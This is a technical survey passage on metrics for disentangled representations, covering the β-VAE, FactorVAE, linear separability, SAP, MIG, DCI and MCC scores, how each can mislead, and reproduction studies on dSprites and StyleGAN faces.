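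The votes fully determine the classifier, so the score no longer depends on an optimiser. Kim and Mnih found the new score much less sensitive to its settings, and an evaluation took a few seconds. Because each coordinate is divided by its standard deviation, stretching it doesn't affect the result.

The K − 1 failure becomes much harder to trigger. The old classifier could identify the missing factor because every coordinate varied when the pairs shared it. The new one receives only the index of the lowest-variance coordinate, and there is such a coordinate even when all of them vary. If a code has exactly four coordinates, one for each of four captured factors out of five, the vote assigns every index to a captured factor and always gets the fifth factor wrong. The score is 80%, compared with 100% under the old method.

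But the repair works only if the code has no spare coordinates. Suppose the same code has six more coordinates, each a mixture of several captured factors. When a captured factor is fixed, its own coordinate has zero variance, which is the lowest. When the missing factor is fixed, all ten coordinates vary as usual, and sampling noise decides which has the lowest variance. The six mixtures therefore have the lowest variance only when the missing factor is fixed, so the majority vote assigns them to that factor. If all ten coordinates are equally likely to come lowest, the classifier now identifies the missing factor 60% of the time, and the score rises from 80% to 92%, even though the extra coordinates carry no information about that factor.

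The FactorVAE score doesn't resolve the second objection either. On the white square, it gives the same results as the β-VAE score for every rotation in the table above. Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed a more thoroughly mixed code from three independent, normally distributed factors:

- c₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.5z₃
- c₂ = 0.4z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5z₃
- c₃ = 0.4z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.6z₃

The next table gives the share of its usual variance that each coordinate keeps when one factor is fixed.

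| Fixed factor | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 62% | 76% | 76% |
| z₂ | 76% | 62% | 76% |
| z₃ | 62% | 62% | 47% |

The lowest value in each row is in a different column, so the majority vote is always right and the score is 1. In a well-separated code, the lowest values would be close to zero. The FactorVAE score depends only on which value in each row is lowest, not how low it is.

A factor can also occupy several coordinates without lowering the score, because the vote can assign all of them to that factor. In *From Core to Detail* (2026), a model trained on 3D Shapes spread each hue evenly over two coordinates and scored 0.80, close to the best VAE's 0.83. This is reasonable if the score is meant to measure modularity, especially for a cyclic factor such as hue, but it means a high score is not evidence of compactness.

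Kim and Mnih noted two further limits. Their score needs data in which one factor can stay fixed while the others vary, and it is unsuitable when the factors are not independent. Both limits apply to the β-VAE score.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) repeated the dSprites experiment in *β-VAE Reproducibility*. They calculated the β-VAE score with the original four factors and again with shape included, and kept all their training runs.

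| Code | Original, four factors | Replication, four factors: mean (median) | Replication, five factors: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58% | 82.39% (81.37%) | 64.31% (63.79%) |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.23% | 89.09% (95.15%) | 74.53% (76.62%) |
| PCA | 84.9% | 88.95% (89.91%) | 69.79% (71.53%) |
| ICA | 42.03% | 83.94% (84.12%) | 68.99% (69.38%) |

With four factors, the β-VAE still beat the ordinary VAE, but by about 7 percentage points instead of 38. Its mean score was almost the same as PCA's. Its median was higher because its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 16 points. ICA's score doubled, which Fil and colleagues attributed to careful tuning. They used only four random starting points, so the averages are imprecise, but the original ranking clearly depended on choices that Higgins and colleagues mentioned only in an appendix.

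The β-VAE came closer to the original figure with convolutional layers, which process an image in small overlapping patches. It often scored close to 100% on four factors and reached about 90% on five. The advantage of a large β did not extend to every dataset. On the rendered version of MPI3D, β = 0.1 gave the best results, and this is a weaker penalty than an ordinary VAE uses.

Fil and colleagues also varied L, the number of pairs per example, from 16 to 256. Larger values raised the scores of PCA and ICA in particular and brought the scores of the different β-VAEs closer together. Judging by the rotated codes, this is because averaging over more pairs reduces the noise, so the classifier can rely on smaller differences between the factors' patterns, even in a badly mixed code. Increasing L can therefore raise the scores while making them less useful for comparing models.

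The classifier's capacity mattered less than Higgins and colleagues feared. Averaged over models on dSprites, a linear classifier scored 77.6% and a small non-linear network 78.8%. A second linear classifier, from a different software library, scored 80.7%. Switching the linear classifier's implementation changed the score more than adding non-linearity did, which supports Kim and Mnih's first objection.

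Finally, Fil and colleagues compared the scores with latent traversals, in which they changed one coordinate at a time and looked at the decoded images. Models with nearly perfect scores had generally learned only two of the five factors well, and even those two were sometimes entangled. Judging traversals is subjective, but here it revealed failures that the scores did not reflect.

### Recent use

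Researchers still report the β-VAE score, and some select models with it. *L-VAE* (Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural, 2025) introduces a VAE that learns the balance between its two training goals. For every model they compared, the team chose the training settings with the highest β-VAE score on validation data, then reported that score and five other disentanglement scores. On dSprites, an ordinary VAE had a β-VAE score of 0.91 and L-VAE had 0.97, while their FactorVAE scores were 0.62 and 0.77. Selecting models this way is risky near the top of the scale, where the β-VAE score may not distinguish a model that captures every factor from one that misses a factor.

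In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) used the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores as benchmarks for a new index that requires no factor labels. On one of their simulated datasets, five of the six models scored at least 0.99 on both, so the scores barely distinguished those five. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) had already criticised the β-VAE score for being close to 100% in many cases.

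A K − 1 failure appears to have occurred on another of Lang and colleagues' datasets, which has four true factors. They trained ten FactorVAE models on it and found at most three informative coordinates in any of them, yet the models' average β-VAE score was 0.99. Their average FactorVAE score was lower, at 0.90, but still above 0.75, the highest score possible for a majority vote over three coordinates, which can identify at most three of the four factors. Some of the weaker coordinates presumably raised the score by taking part in the vote, as the spare coordinates did in the example above.

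Other recent work uses different measures. *From Core to Detail* reports the FactorVAE score and two scores that measure how each factor is distributed over the coordinates. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) evaluates a β-VAE on dSprites with InfoMEC, a newer set of scores that uses the mutual information between individual coordinates and factors.

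## Linear separability as a score for image generators

The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores both begin by encoding images, which a plain GAN cannot do. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) faced this problem in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* when they wanted to compare the latent space of StyleGAN, their new GAN that produces photorealistic faces, with that of an ordinary GAN. They drew codes at random, generated an image from each and labeled the images with a classifier, which gave them pairs of codes and labels for a linear probe. This let them avoid training an extra network to map images back to codes, which they didn't want to spend effort on because it was not part of the generator.

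### Why the input space may have to be warped

StyleGAN has two latent spaces, Z and W, each with 512 dimensions. The input code z, in Z, comes from a normal distribution. A mapping network of eight layers turns z into an intermediate code w, in W. The part of the generator that draws the image never receives z. An affine map of w sets the strength of the image features at each layer of that part.

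Karras and colleagues argued that Z cannot be fully disentangled with typical datasets. In their example, the training set has no men with long hair. The distribution over Z is fixed in advance, and the generator has to produce each combination of attributes about as often as it occurs in the training data. No part of Z can represent long-haired men, so the other combinations have to fill the space, which bends the boundaries between them.

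Suppose one hyperplane in Z separates men from women and another separates short hair from long hair. Unless the two are parallel, they cut Z into four regions, and a normal distribution gives each region a positive probability, so the generator would produce some long-haired men. If it never does, either the hyperplanes are parallel or at least one boundary is curved.

W does not have this constraint because the mapping network determines its distribution. The network can leave the region for long-haired men empty and keep both boundaries flat. Karras and colleagues expected training to favor this arrangement because, they reasoned, realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled code. They also remarked that the problem does not show up in artificial datasets built for disentanglement research, which contain all combinations of attributes equally often.

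### How the score works

The separability score takes five steps:

1. Train one classifier for each of the 40 CelebA attributes, using CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-resolution face photographs with the same labels.
2. Generate 200,000 images from random codes and label them with the classifier for one attribute.
3. Discard the half of the images about which the classifier is least confident.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine (SVM) to predict the label from the remaining 100,000 codes. An SVM of this kind is a linear probe that looks for the hyperplane with the widest margin between two groups.
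5. Compute the conditional entropy H(Y|X), where Y is the classifier's label and X is the side of the hyperplane on which the code lies.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the side is known. If a share p of the images on one side have the attribute, the entropy on that side is

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

and H(Y|X) is the average over the two sides, weighted by the number of images on each. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A perfect hyperplane leaves 0 nats, and a useless one leaves at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The final score is exp(Σ H(Y|X)), with the sum running over all 40 attributes. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 1.

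The score requires labelled photographs to train the classifiers. Karras and colleagues presented it as computable for any generator and dataset, but reported it only for generators trained on FFHQ, their collection of 70,000 faces. The table shows their main results. The last column gives the accuracy that would leave the same entropy if every attribute were evenly split and errors were equally common on both sides of the hyperplane.

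| Generator | Space | Score | Average entropy per attribute | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 10.78 | 0.059 nats | 98.9% |
| Traditional with mapping network | Z | 170.29 | 0.128 nats | 97.2% |
| Traditional with mapping network | W | 6.52 | 0.047 nats | 99.2% |
| Style-based without mapping network | Z | 9.88 | 0.057 nats | 99.0% |
| StyleGAN | W | 3.79 | 0.033 nats | 99.5% |

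The exponential makes the differences look larger. A score of 170.29 is 45 times as high as 3.79, but the average entropies differ by a factor of less than four and the equivalent accuracies by 2.3 percentage points. The score also depends on the number of attributes. With 20 attributes and the same average entropy, the traditional generator would score 3.28, which looks better than StyleGAN's result on 40. Scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same attributes and, preferably, the same classifiers, as Karras and colleagues' scores are.

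Most of the improvement from 10.78 to 3.79 depends on the mapping network. Without one, the style-based design barely beat the traditional generator. The mapping network also explains the score of 170.29. It can undo almost any warping of Z before the rest of the generator, so training no longer discourages that warping. The released StyleGAN model shows the same pattern, with scores of about 165.0 in Z and 3.74 in W, according to the official documentation copied in Ecosyste.ms' *StyleGAN*.

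### A generator can improve its score by losing an attribute

H(Y|X) is never larger than H(Y), the entropy of the label by itself, because knowing the side of the hyperplane cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about the label. H(Y) is small for any attribute that nearly all images have or nearly all lack. If 1% of the images that survive the filter show eyeglasses, H(Y) is 0.056 nats, so H(Y|X) for eyeglasses is below the traditional generator's average of 0.059 however poorly the hyperplane separates the images.

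If a generator gives each of the 40 attributes to 1% of its images, and no direction in its latent space predicts any of them, its score is exp(40 × 0.056), or about 9.4, which is better than the traditional generator's 10.78. A generator that produces the same face every time gets the best possible score, 1.

Suppose eyeglasses contribute 0.1 nats to StyleGAN's total. If the generator stopped producing eyeglasses and nothing else changed, its score would fall from 3.79 to 3.43. The four versions of StyleGAN that Karras and colleagues compared in W, which differ in their noise inputs and training, score between 3.51 and 3.79, so losing even one attribute could change the score by more than the full range among them.

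Generators do vary in this way. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN, partly because faces with eyeglasses were so rare. Karras and colleagues had based their traditional generator on the same design. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found only 31 of the 40 attributes usable in images from StyleGAN2, StyleGAN's successor. For the other nine, including baldness and moustaches, fewer than 5% of the images fell on one side. Wu and colleagues left these nine out of their measurements, whereas the separability score includes all 40.

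Dividing each H(Y|X) by H(Y) would remove the advantage, although the ratio would be noisy for very rare attributes. Comparing the two latent spaces of a single generator also avoids the problem, because a code z and its counterpart w produce the same image, so H(Y) is identical for both spaces. The comparison between 165.0 and 3.74 is therefore sounder than that between 10.78 and 3.79, which involves two generators that may produce different mixtures of faces.

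### Discarding the uncertain images

Attribute classifiers are unreliable on ambiguous images, such as those of middle-aged people when the label is "young" or "old". Leaving those images out is sensible for finding a direction that tracks age. It is more questionable when computing a score, because ambiguous images tend to have codes near the boundary, where the hyperplane makes most of its mistakes.

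Shen and colleagues' InterFaceGAN experiments show how large the effect can be. They labelled their 500,000 faces with a classifier trained on CelebA and, for each attribute, kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring images. They trained a linear SVM on the codes of 70% of these images, then tested it on the remaining 30% and on 480,000 images with no confidence filter.

| Attribute | Confident images | All images |
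|---|---|---|
| Pose (left or right) | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The figure for eyeglasses on all images may be worse than it looks. If fewer than about 20% of the faces wore eyeglasses, as their rarity suggests, always answering "no eyeglasses" would have been more accurate than the hyperplane.

InterFaceGAN kept only 4% of its images, while the separability score keeps half, so the score should be less inflated. To roughly estimate the difference, suppose that the classifier's score for age and the probe's output are both normally distributed, centred on their boundaries, and correlated just strongly enough for the probe to be right 75.3% of the time. The probe would then be right for about 99% of the most extreme 4% of images, 88% of the half on which the classifier is more confident, and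 only 63% of the half that the separability score discards.

However, part of the drop in InterFaceGAN's accuracy comes from the labels. Code of this type on Hugging Face labels every image outside the two confident groups as positive or negative, depending on whether its score is above or below the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores. A face that is neither young nor old still gets one of those labels, and no probe can be expected to predict which one reliably.

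Shukor, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space*, avoided both the filter and the classifier. They encoded real CelebA-HQ photographs with a network trained to invert StyleGAN2, used the labels that come with the photographs, and tested SVMs on held-out images. Accuracy averaged 83.4% over the 40 attributes and was 63.5% for the worst one. The codes are in W+, an extended version of W with a separate w for each layer of the generator, and encoder errors probably reduced accuracy somewhat. Even so, the results are far below the roughly 99% that the separability scores imply.

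The classifier's labels can also be biased in ways that a confidence filter does not correct. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier recognised lipstick on women but could miss it on men, and that a grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on women. Such classifiers have learned associations from their training photographs. A hyperplane that predicts the label "lipstick" may therefore be partly predicting gender, but its accuracy would still count as good separability for lipstick.

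### Accurate hyperplanes with overlapping directions

Each SVM in the separability score is fitted separately, and the score does not depend on how the 40 hyperplanes relate to one another. This can go wrong in the example of the long-haired men. If short-haired men, short-haired women and long-haired women lie along a single axis in that order, one threshold separates the sexes and another separates the hair lengths, both without error, so both attributes contribute zero entropy. But the attributes share one direction, so moving a man's code towards long hair turns him into a woman before the hair becomes long.

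Shen and colleagues measured the overlap in Progressive GAN as the cosine of the angle between the hyperplanes' normals, the directions perpendicular to them. A cosine of 0 means the normals are at right angles, and 1 means they coincide. The cosine was 0.49 for age and gender, 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses, and 0.38 for age and eyeglasses. The normals for pose and smile were almost at right angles to all the others. The hyperplanes for age and gender were 97.9% and 98.7% accurate on confident images, but faces edited to look older also tended to become male.

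Because Z has a fixed distribution, two attributes that are linear in z and correlated in the images must have overlapping directions. If z has a standard normal distribution and n₁ and n₂ are unit normal vectors, the correlation between n₁·z and n₂·z is exactly n₁·n₂, the cosine of the angle between n₁ and n₂. The measured values fit this relationship reasonably well. Across the generated faces, the correlation was 0.42 for age and gender, 0.47 for gender and eyeglasses, and 0.35 for age and eyeglasses. Shen and colleagues traced these associations to the training photographs, in which older men wear eyeglasses more often.

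Overlap of this sort is fairly easy to correct. To change age without changing gender, Shen and colleagues subtract from the age direction its projection onto the gender direction:

n₁′ = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂.

The dot product of n₁′ and n₂ is zero, so moving along n₁′ doesn't change the gender probe's output. Because the cosine between n₁ and n₂ is 0.49, each step along n₁′ still raises the age probe's output by 1 − 0.49², or 76%, of what a step along n₁ would. In Progressive GAN, the corrected direction aged faces without making them male, and a similar correction for two attributes at once added eyeglasses while preserving age and gender.

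The success of the projection shows that a probe's normal, the direction used to read an attribute, need not be the right direction for changing it. If the code is an affine map of the factors, c = Az + b, changing one factor alone moves the code along a column of A. The normals found by linear probes are the rows of A⁻¹, which match the columns of A in direction only in special cases, such as when A is a rotation. In this linear setting, overlapping normals make editing harder but do not show that the factors are inseparable.

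In StyleGAN's W space, moving a code along the age direction added eyeglasses to the face, even though the age and eyeglasses directions were nearly orthogonal. Subtracting the age direction's projection onto the eyeglasses direction therefore changed almost nothing. This correction can only hold the eyeglasses probe's output constant, and that output had already stayed nearly constant while the eyeglasses appeared.

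A probe that is accurate on sampled codes can still fail in this way, because an edit may move a code outside the region where sampled codes lie. Karras and colleagues pointed out that W may contain regions that the mapping network never reaches. No SVM has been trained on codes from those regions, so its predictions about eyeglasses may be unreliable there. Shen and colleagues showed the failure on example faces but did not measure how often it happens. They still found that edits in W generally worked better than edits in Z, especially long ones. The projection fixed the link between age and eyeglasses in Z but not in W, even though W had the much better separability score.

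### StyleSpace

Wu and colleagues studied the next step in the generator after w. In StyleGAN2, a separate affine map at each layer turns w into style parameters, each of which controls one channel of the image features. Wu and colleagues call the space of all these parameters StyleSpace, or S. It has 9,088 dimensions for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

They compared Z, W and S using DCI, three scores based on how predictors of each attribute depend on individual coordinates. "Disentanglement" corresponds to modularity, "completeness" corresponds to compactness, and "informativeness" is the predictors' accuracy. Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022) repeated the measurements on the next version, StyleGAN3, in *Third Time's the Charm?*

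| Generator | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| StyleGAN2 | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleGAN2 | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3 | Z | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3 | W | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3 | S | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

In StyleGAN2, W and S are almost equal in informativeness but differ widely in the other two columns. For linear probes, the similar informativeness is expected because a code in StyleSpace is an affine function of w. Every linear probe on S therefore has an equivalent on W, so no score based on the best attainable linear separation could be better for S than for W.

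The absolute figures for informativeness are inflated because Wu and colleagues trained and tested only on the 2% of images with the highest classifier outputs for each attribute and the 2% with the lowest. They did this for all three spaces, so it doesn't explain the gap between W and S.

The gap affects image editing. Wu and colleagues searched StyleSpace for single channels that control an attribute. They used 1,000 example faces with each attribute and checked the 30 most promising channels by eye. For 16 of 26 attributes, including grey hair, lipstick and gender, they found at least one channel that changed the attribute cleanly. Most of the other ten involve several visible features. No single channel made a face younger, for instance, but separate channels controlled wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses. In W, by contrast, individual coordinates usually changed several attributes at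 once.

### Attribute Dependency

To compare editing methods, Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency, which measures the side effects of an edit. It requires a generator and a set of attribute classifiers, but no hyperplane has to exist. For a target such as grey hair, the procedure is as follows:

1. Select images with little or no grey hair.
2. Edit each one until the grey-hair classifier's logit has moved by a set amount, for example one standard deviation of that logit over a large set of generated images.
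3. Record how far the logits of all the other attributes have moved, each in units of its own standard deviation.
4. Average these changes over the attributes and images to get mean-AD, or take the largest change for each image and average those to get max-AD.

Lower values are better. Because the second step fixes the size of the intended change, a method can't score better simply by making weaker edits. Mean-AD and max-AD can differ widely for the same edit. If adding grey hair shifts age by 0.6 standard deviations and eyeglasses by 0.3, and leaves 28 other attributes unchanged, mean-AD is 0.03 while max-AD is 0.6.

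Wu and colleagues compared three methods of editing gender, grey hair and lipstick: their own single channels, InterFaceGAN's hyperplanes, and GANSpace, which finds directions with PCA. The single channels had the lowest mean-AD for all three attributes at every edit strength. In the example images, InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit sometimes changed the person's identity, and its grey-hair edit added wrinkles.

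Attribute Dependency still relies on classifiers that confuse lipstick with gender. To reduce the effect of such errors, Wu and colleagues measured changes in the logits instead of the yes-or-no labels. A man with lipstick may get the wrong label, but the logit still moves in the right direction as the lipstick gets stronger. As a control, they kept the code fixed and changed only the random fine detail of hair, skin and background, to measure how much the logits vary when the code does not. Attribute Dependency can't detect side effects for which there is no classifier, so they measured changes of identity separately with a face-recognition network. Their single channels also did best on that test.

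### Where the separability score was right

Karras and colleagues used the score to support the claim that W is less entangled than Z, and later measurements agree. W scores higher than Z on all three DCI measures in both StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, and Shen and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their edits. Rare attributes cannot distort this comparison, because both spaces belong to the same generator. The difference in linear decodability is also large, with an informativeness of 0.72 for Z and 0.97 for W in StyleGAN2. A linear measure is adequate for detecting a curved space, and curvature is what one would expect from the missing-combination argument.

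Separability is less helpful for choosing between designs. Karras and colleagues introduced a second measure in the same paper, perceptual path length, which is based on how much an image changes to a human eye when its code moves a tiny distance towards another code. Shorter paths suggest a smoother latent space. Adding noise inputs to the generator cut the path length in W from 446 to 201 but moved separability only from 3.61 to 3.54. Deepening the mapping network from two layers to eight improved separability from 6.25 to 3.79 but slightly worsened path length, from 218 to 234.

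Unlike path length, separability mostly did not catch on. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) describes both but counts only path length among the more popular measures. Separability is harder to compute, which may be part of the reason. According to the documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms, it took ten hours on one GPU, compared with 55 minutes for path length. Separability also needs attribute labels, which path length does not.

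### What researchers used in 2025 and 2026

No single score has become dominant. Many newer image models have an encoder, so researchers no longer need to label generated images and can apply the standard disentanglement metrics directly. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports DCI, the FactorVAE score and MIG, which compares the two coordinates that carry the most information about each factor. *Decafs* (2026) reports the same three scores and SAP.

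For the CelebA attributes, *From Core to Detail* uses a score called TAD, which tests each coordinate as a classifier by itself. An attribute counts as captured if its best coordinate has an AUROC of at least 0.75 and the attribute shares little information with the others. TAD adds up the differences in AUROC between the best and second-best coordinates for the captured attributes. Unlike the best linear separation, TAD can change a great deal when the code rotates. Because TAD uses AUROC, an attribute doesn't score higher just because it is rare.

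*Boosting Latent Diffusion Models via Disentangled Representation Alignment* (2026) revives the linear probe in a simpler form. It studies the VAEs used in latent diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise from a code and then decoding it, and reports linear-probe results for attributes as a measure of "semantic disentanglement". On CelebA, the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, rose from 0.622 for the weakest of four VAEs to 0.665 for the strongest. Image quality improved in the same order, as did the probe's results on clothing and animal attributes. With only four models, this is modest evidence that linear decodability predicts how useful a VAE is for diffusion, and it doesn't show that the better VAEs encode factors separately.

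Work on image editing increasingly measures the side effects of edits and relies less on the assumption that hyperplanes separate attributes. *Language-Guided Trajectory Traversal in Disentangled Stable Diffusion Latent Space* (2025) edits medical images with text prompts and allows the codes for an attribute to follow a curved path. Its metric, Classifier Flip Rate along a Trajectory, tests whether an attribute classifier changes its decision more often when the edit targets that attribute than when it targets another.

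Mitcheff, Khan and Czajka (2025), in *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Decoder-Based Generative Model's Latent Space*, search for a new latent code for each image instead of using a fixed direction. They edit iris images generated by a version of StyleGAN2, and note that nobody had yet demonstrated separating hyperplanes for iris attributes as Shen and colleagues had for faces. Their search penalises changes to the eye's identity and large movements in the latent space. Adjusting sharpness also changed the iris's shape, so they added a penalty for shape changes, which let them alter sharpness alone.

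## Probe accuracy beside other disentanglement metrics

A linear probe uses the whole code, so its accuracy does not show which coordinates carry a factor. Most disentanglement metrics are meant to measure this. Some, such as SAP and DCI, also train predictors of the factors, often linear ones, but they score how the prediction spreads over the coordinates. They can therefore give a low score to a code that a probe decodes perfectly.

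### The explicitness and modularity scores

In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer score the two properties separately. Their explicitness score is a form of probe accuracy. For each value of each factor, a logistic regression on the whole code predicts whether the factor has that value, and the score is the average AUC. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so Carbonneau and colleagues rescale the score to run from 0 to 1.

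The modularity score examines one coordinate at a time and uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For a factor v and a coordinate c, it is I(v; c) = H(v) − H(v|c), where H is the entropy. Implementations usually estimate it by sorting both variables into bins. If v* is the factor about which the coordinate c carries the most information, and K is the number of factors, the coordinate's score is

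1 − Σ I(v; c)² / [(K − 1) I(v*; c)²],

with the sum running over all factors except v*. The overall score is the average over coordinates. A coordinate that carries information about only one factor gets 1, and one that is equally informative about all of them gets 0. The squares make the score lenient. With two factors, a coordinate that carries 30% as much information about the second as about the first still scores 0.91.

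### SAP and MIG

The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score is the difference between how well the best and second-best single coordinates predict a factor, averaged over the factors. Each predictor uses one coordinate and is a linear regression scored by R² for continuous factors, or a simple classifier scored by accuracy for categorical ones.

The mutual information gap (MIG) makes the same comparison with mutual information. For a factor v, let c₁ and c₂ be the coordinates with the most and second-most information about it. Then

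MIG = [I(v; c₁) − I(v; c₂)] / H(v),

again averaged over the factors. Dividing by the entropy limits the score to between 0 and 1.

Both metrics mainly measure compactness. If two coordinates carry a factor equally well, the gap is zero. Neither metric penalises a coordinate for carrying several factors, as Locatello and colleagues point out in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose a square can occupy any cell of a 10 × 10 grid, with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 9, and a code stores 10 × column + row on its first coordinate and nothing on its second. The first coordinate determines both factors, so with exact mutual information the MIG is a perfect 1, although the code is not modular at all. A linear probe is the better test here, since its R² is 0.99 for the column but only 0.01 for the row.

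### The three DCI scores

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) train one predictor per factor on the whole code and record how important each coordinate is to that predictor. With lasso regression, the importance Rᵢⱼ of coordinate i for factor j is the absolute value of the coordinate's weight, after standardising the variables. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the importance depends on how much the trees use the coordinate.

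The disentanglement score measures modularity. Dividing coordinate i's importances by their sum gives shares Pᵢⱼ, and the coordinate's score is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ,

where the logarithm has base K, the number of factors. Dᵢ is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score weights each coordinate by its share of the total importance, so unused coordinates hardly count.

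Completeness measures compactness in the same way, but it takes shares over the coordinates for each factor and uses the number of coordinates as the base of the logarithm. Informativeness is the predictors' error or, in later work, one minus that error. With a linear predictor, it measures explicitness and amounts to probe accuracy.

Eastwood and Williams acknowledged that informativeness overlaps with disentanglement when the predictor is linear, because a linear predictor can extract only what the code represents explicitly. They expected the overlap to disappear with a powerful enough predictor. Their experiment used ten-coordinate codes for pictures of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour components, and the choice of predictor changed the ranking.

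| Code | Prediction error, lasso | Prediction error, random forest | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| VAE | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| β-VAE | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| InfoGAN | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

InfoGAN's code was much more informative than the VAE's when measured with a linear predictor, but less informative when measured with a random forest. The order changed partly because one viewing angle runs through a full circle, and several coordinates resembled its sine or cosine, which a linear predictor cannot convert back into an angle.

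### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does not train a predictor. It takes the absolute correlation between every factor and every coordinate, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and averages the correlations in that pairing:

MCC = (1/K) max Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, c_π(j))|,

where the maximum runs over all pairings π of factors with coordinates. With the ordinary Pearson correlation, an MCC of 1 means that each factor has a coordinate that is a linear function of it alone. The metric thus combines modularity, compactness and linearity in one number. Some researchers use rank correlations instead, which accept any increasing or decreasing function.

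MCC is the standard metric in research on identifiability, which studies when a model must recover the true factors. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI.

### Scoring the white square

The next table shows these metrics for the white square, with x and y again independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The explicitness score, modularity score, MIG and SAP use the signs of x and y as labels, while R², DCI and MCC use their values. The importances for DCI are the absolute weights of an unpenalised linear regression. For comparison, the table also includes the β-VAE score, which comes from the classifier that predicts which factor was held fixed.

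| Metric | Property | (x, y) | Rotated by 10° | Rotated by 40° | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear R² | Explicitness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explicitness score | Explicitness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE score | Meant for modularity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Modularity score | Modularity | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | Modularity | 1 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | Compactness | 1 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 |
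| MIG | Compactness | 1 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0 |
| SAP (gap in accuracy) | Compactness | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0 |
| MCC | Modularity and compactness | 1 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The first code scores best or ties for best on every metric, but the metrics differ in how low they score the other three. After a rotation of 10°, the modularity score is still 0.99, while DCI disentanglement has dropped to 0.39. Each coordinate then gets 97% of its variance from one factor and 3% from the other. DCI uses the weights instead of their squares, so the minor factor's share is 15%, which is enough to make the entropy high.

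The metrics also have different ranges. SAP cannot exceed 0.5 here, because guessing the sign of x from an irrelevant coordinate is right half the time. MCC never falls below 0.71 for a rotation of two factors, so 0.71 is the worst possible result in this example rather than a moderate one. With four evenly mixed factors, MCC would be 0.5.

A rotated code can score low even when the model is not at fault. Eastwood and Williams note that if the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose distribution is the same in every direction, nothing in the data determines the rotation. Disentanglement and completeness then depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, and only informativeness remains valid. Carbonneau and colleagues go further and argue that a good metric should find the right axes before scoring any code.

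### DCI-ES: a curve instead of one probe

The teapot experiment gave different answers for a linear predictor and a random forest. Eastwood and colleagues made this dependence part of the measurement. Their DCI-ES framework adds explicitness (E) and size (S) to the three DCI scores. For each factor, they train probes of increasing capacity, from κ₁ to κ_T, and plot the loss on test data against capacity. Informativeness comes from the lowest point of the curve. Explicitness comes from the area A between the curve and a horizontal line through that lowest point, up to the capacity where the curve reaches it:

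E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)].

Here ℓ_b is the loss from guessing without the code, for instance by always predicting the mean, and ℓ* is the best possible loss, often zero. E is 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as probe capacity grows, and 1 if the smallest probe does as well as any larger one.

For example, suppose the capacity runs from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, with ℓ_b = 1 and ℓ* = 0. A code whose losses are 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0 has A = 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45. The denominator is 2, so E is about 0.78. A code that a linear probe decodes perfectly has zero loss at every capacity, so its E is 1 even if it mixes the factors thoroughly.

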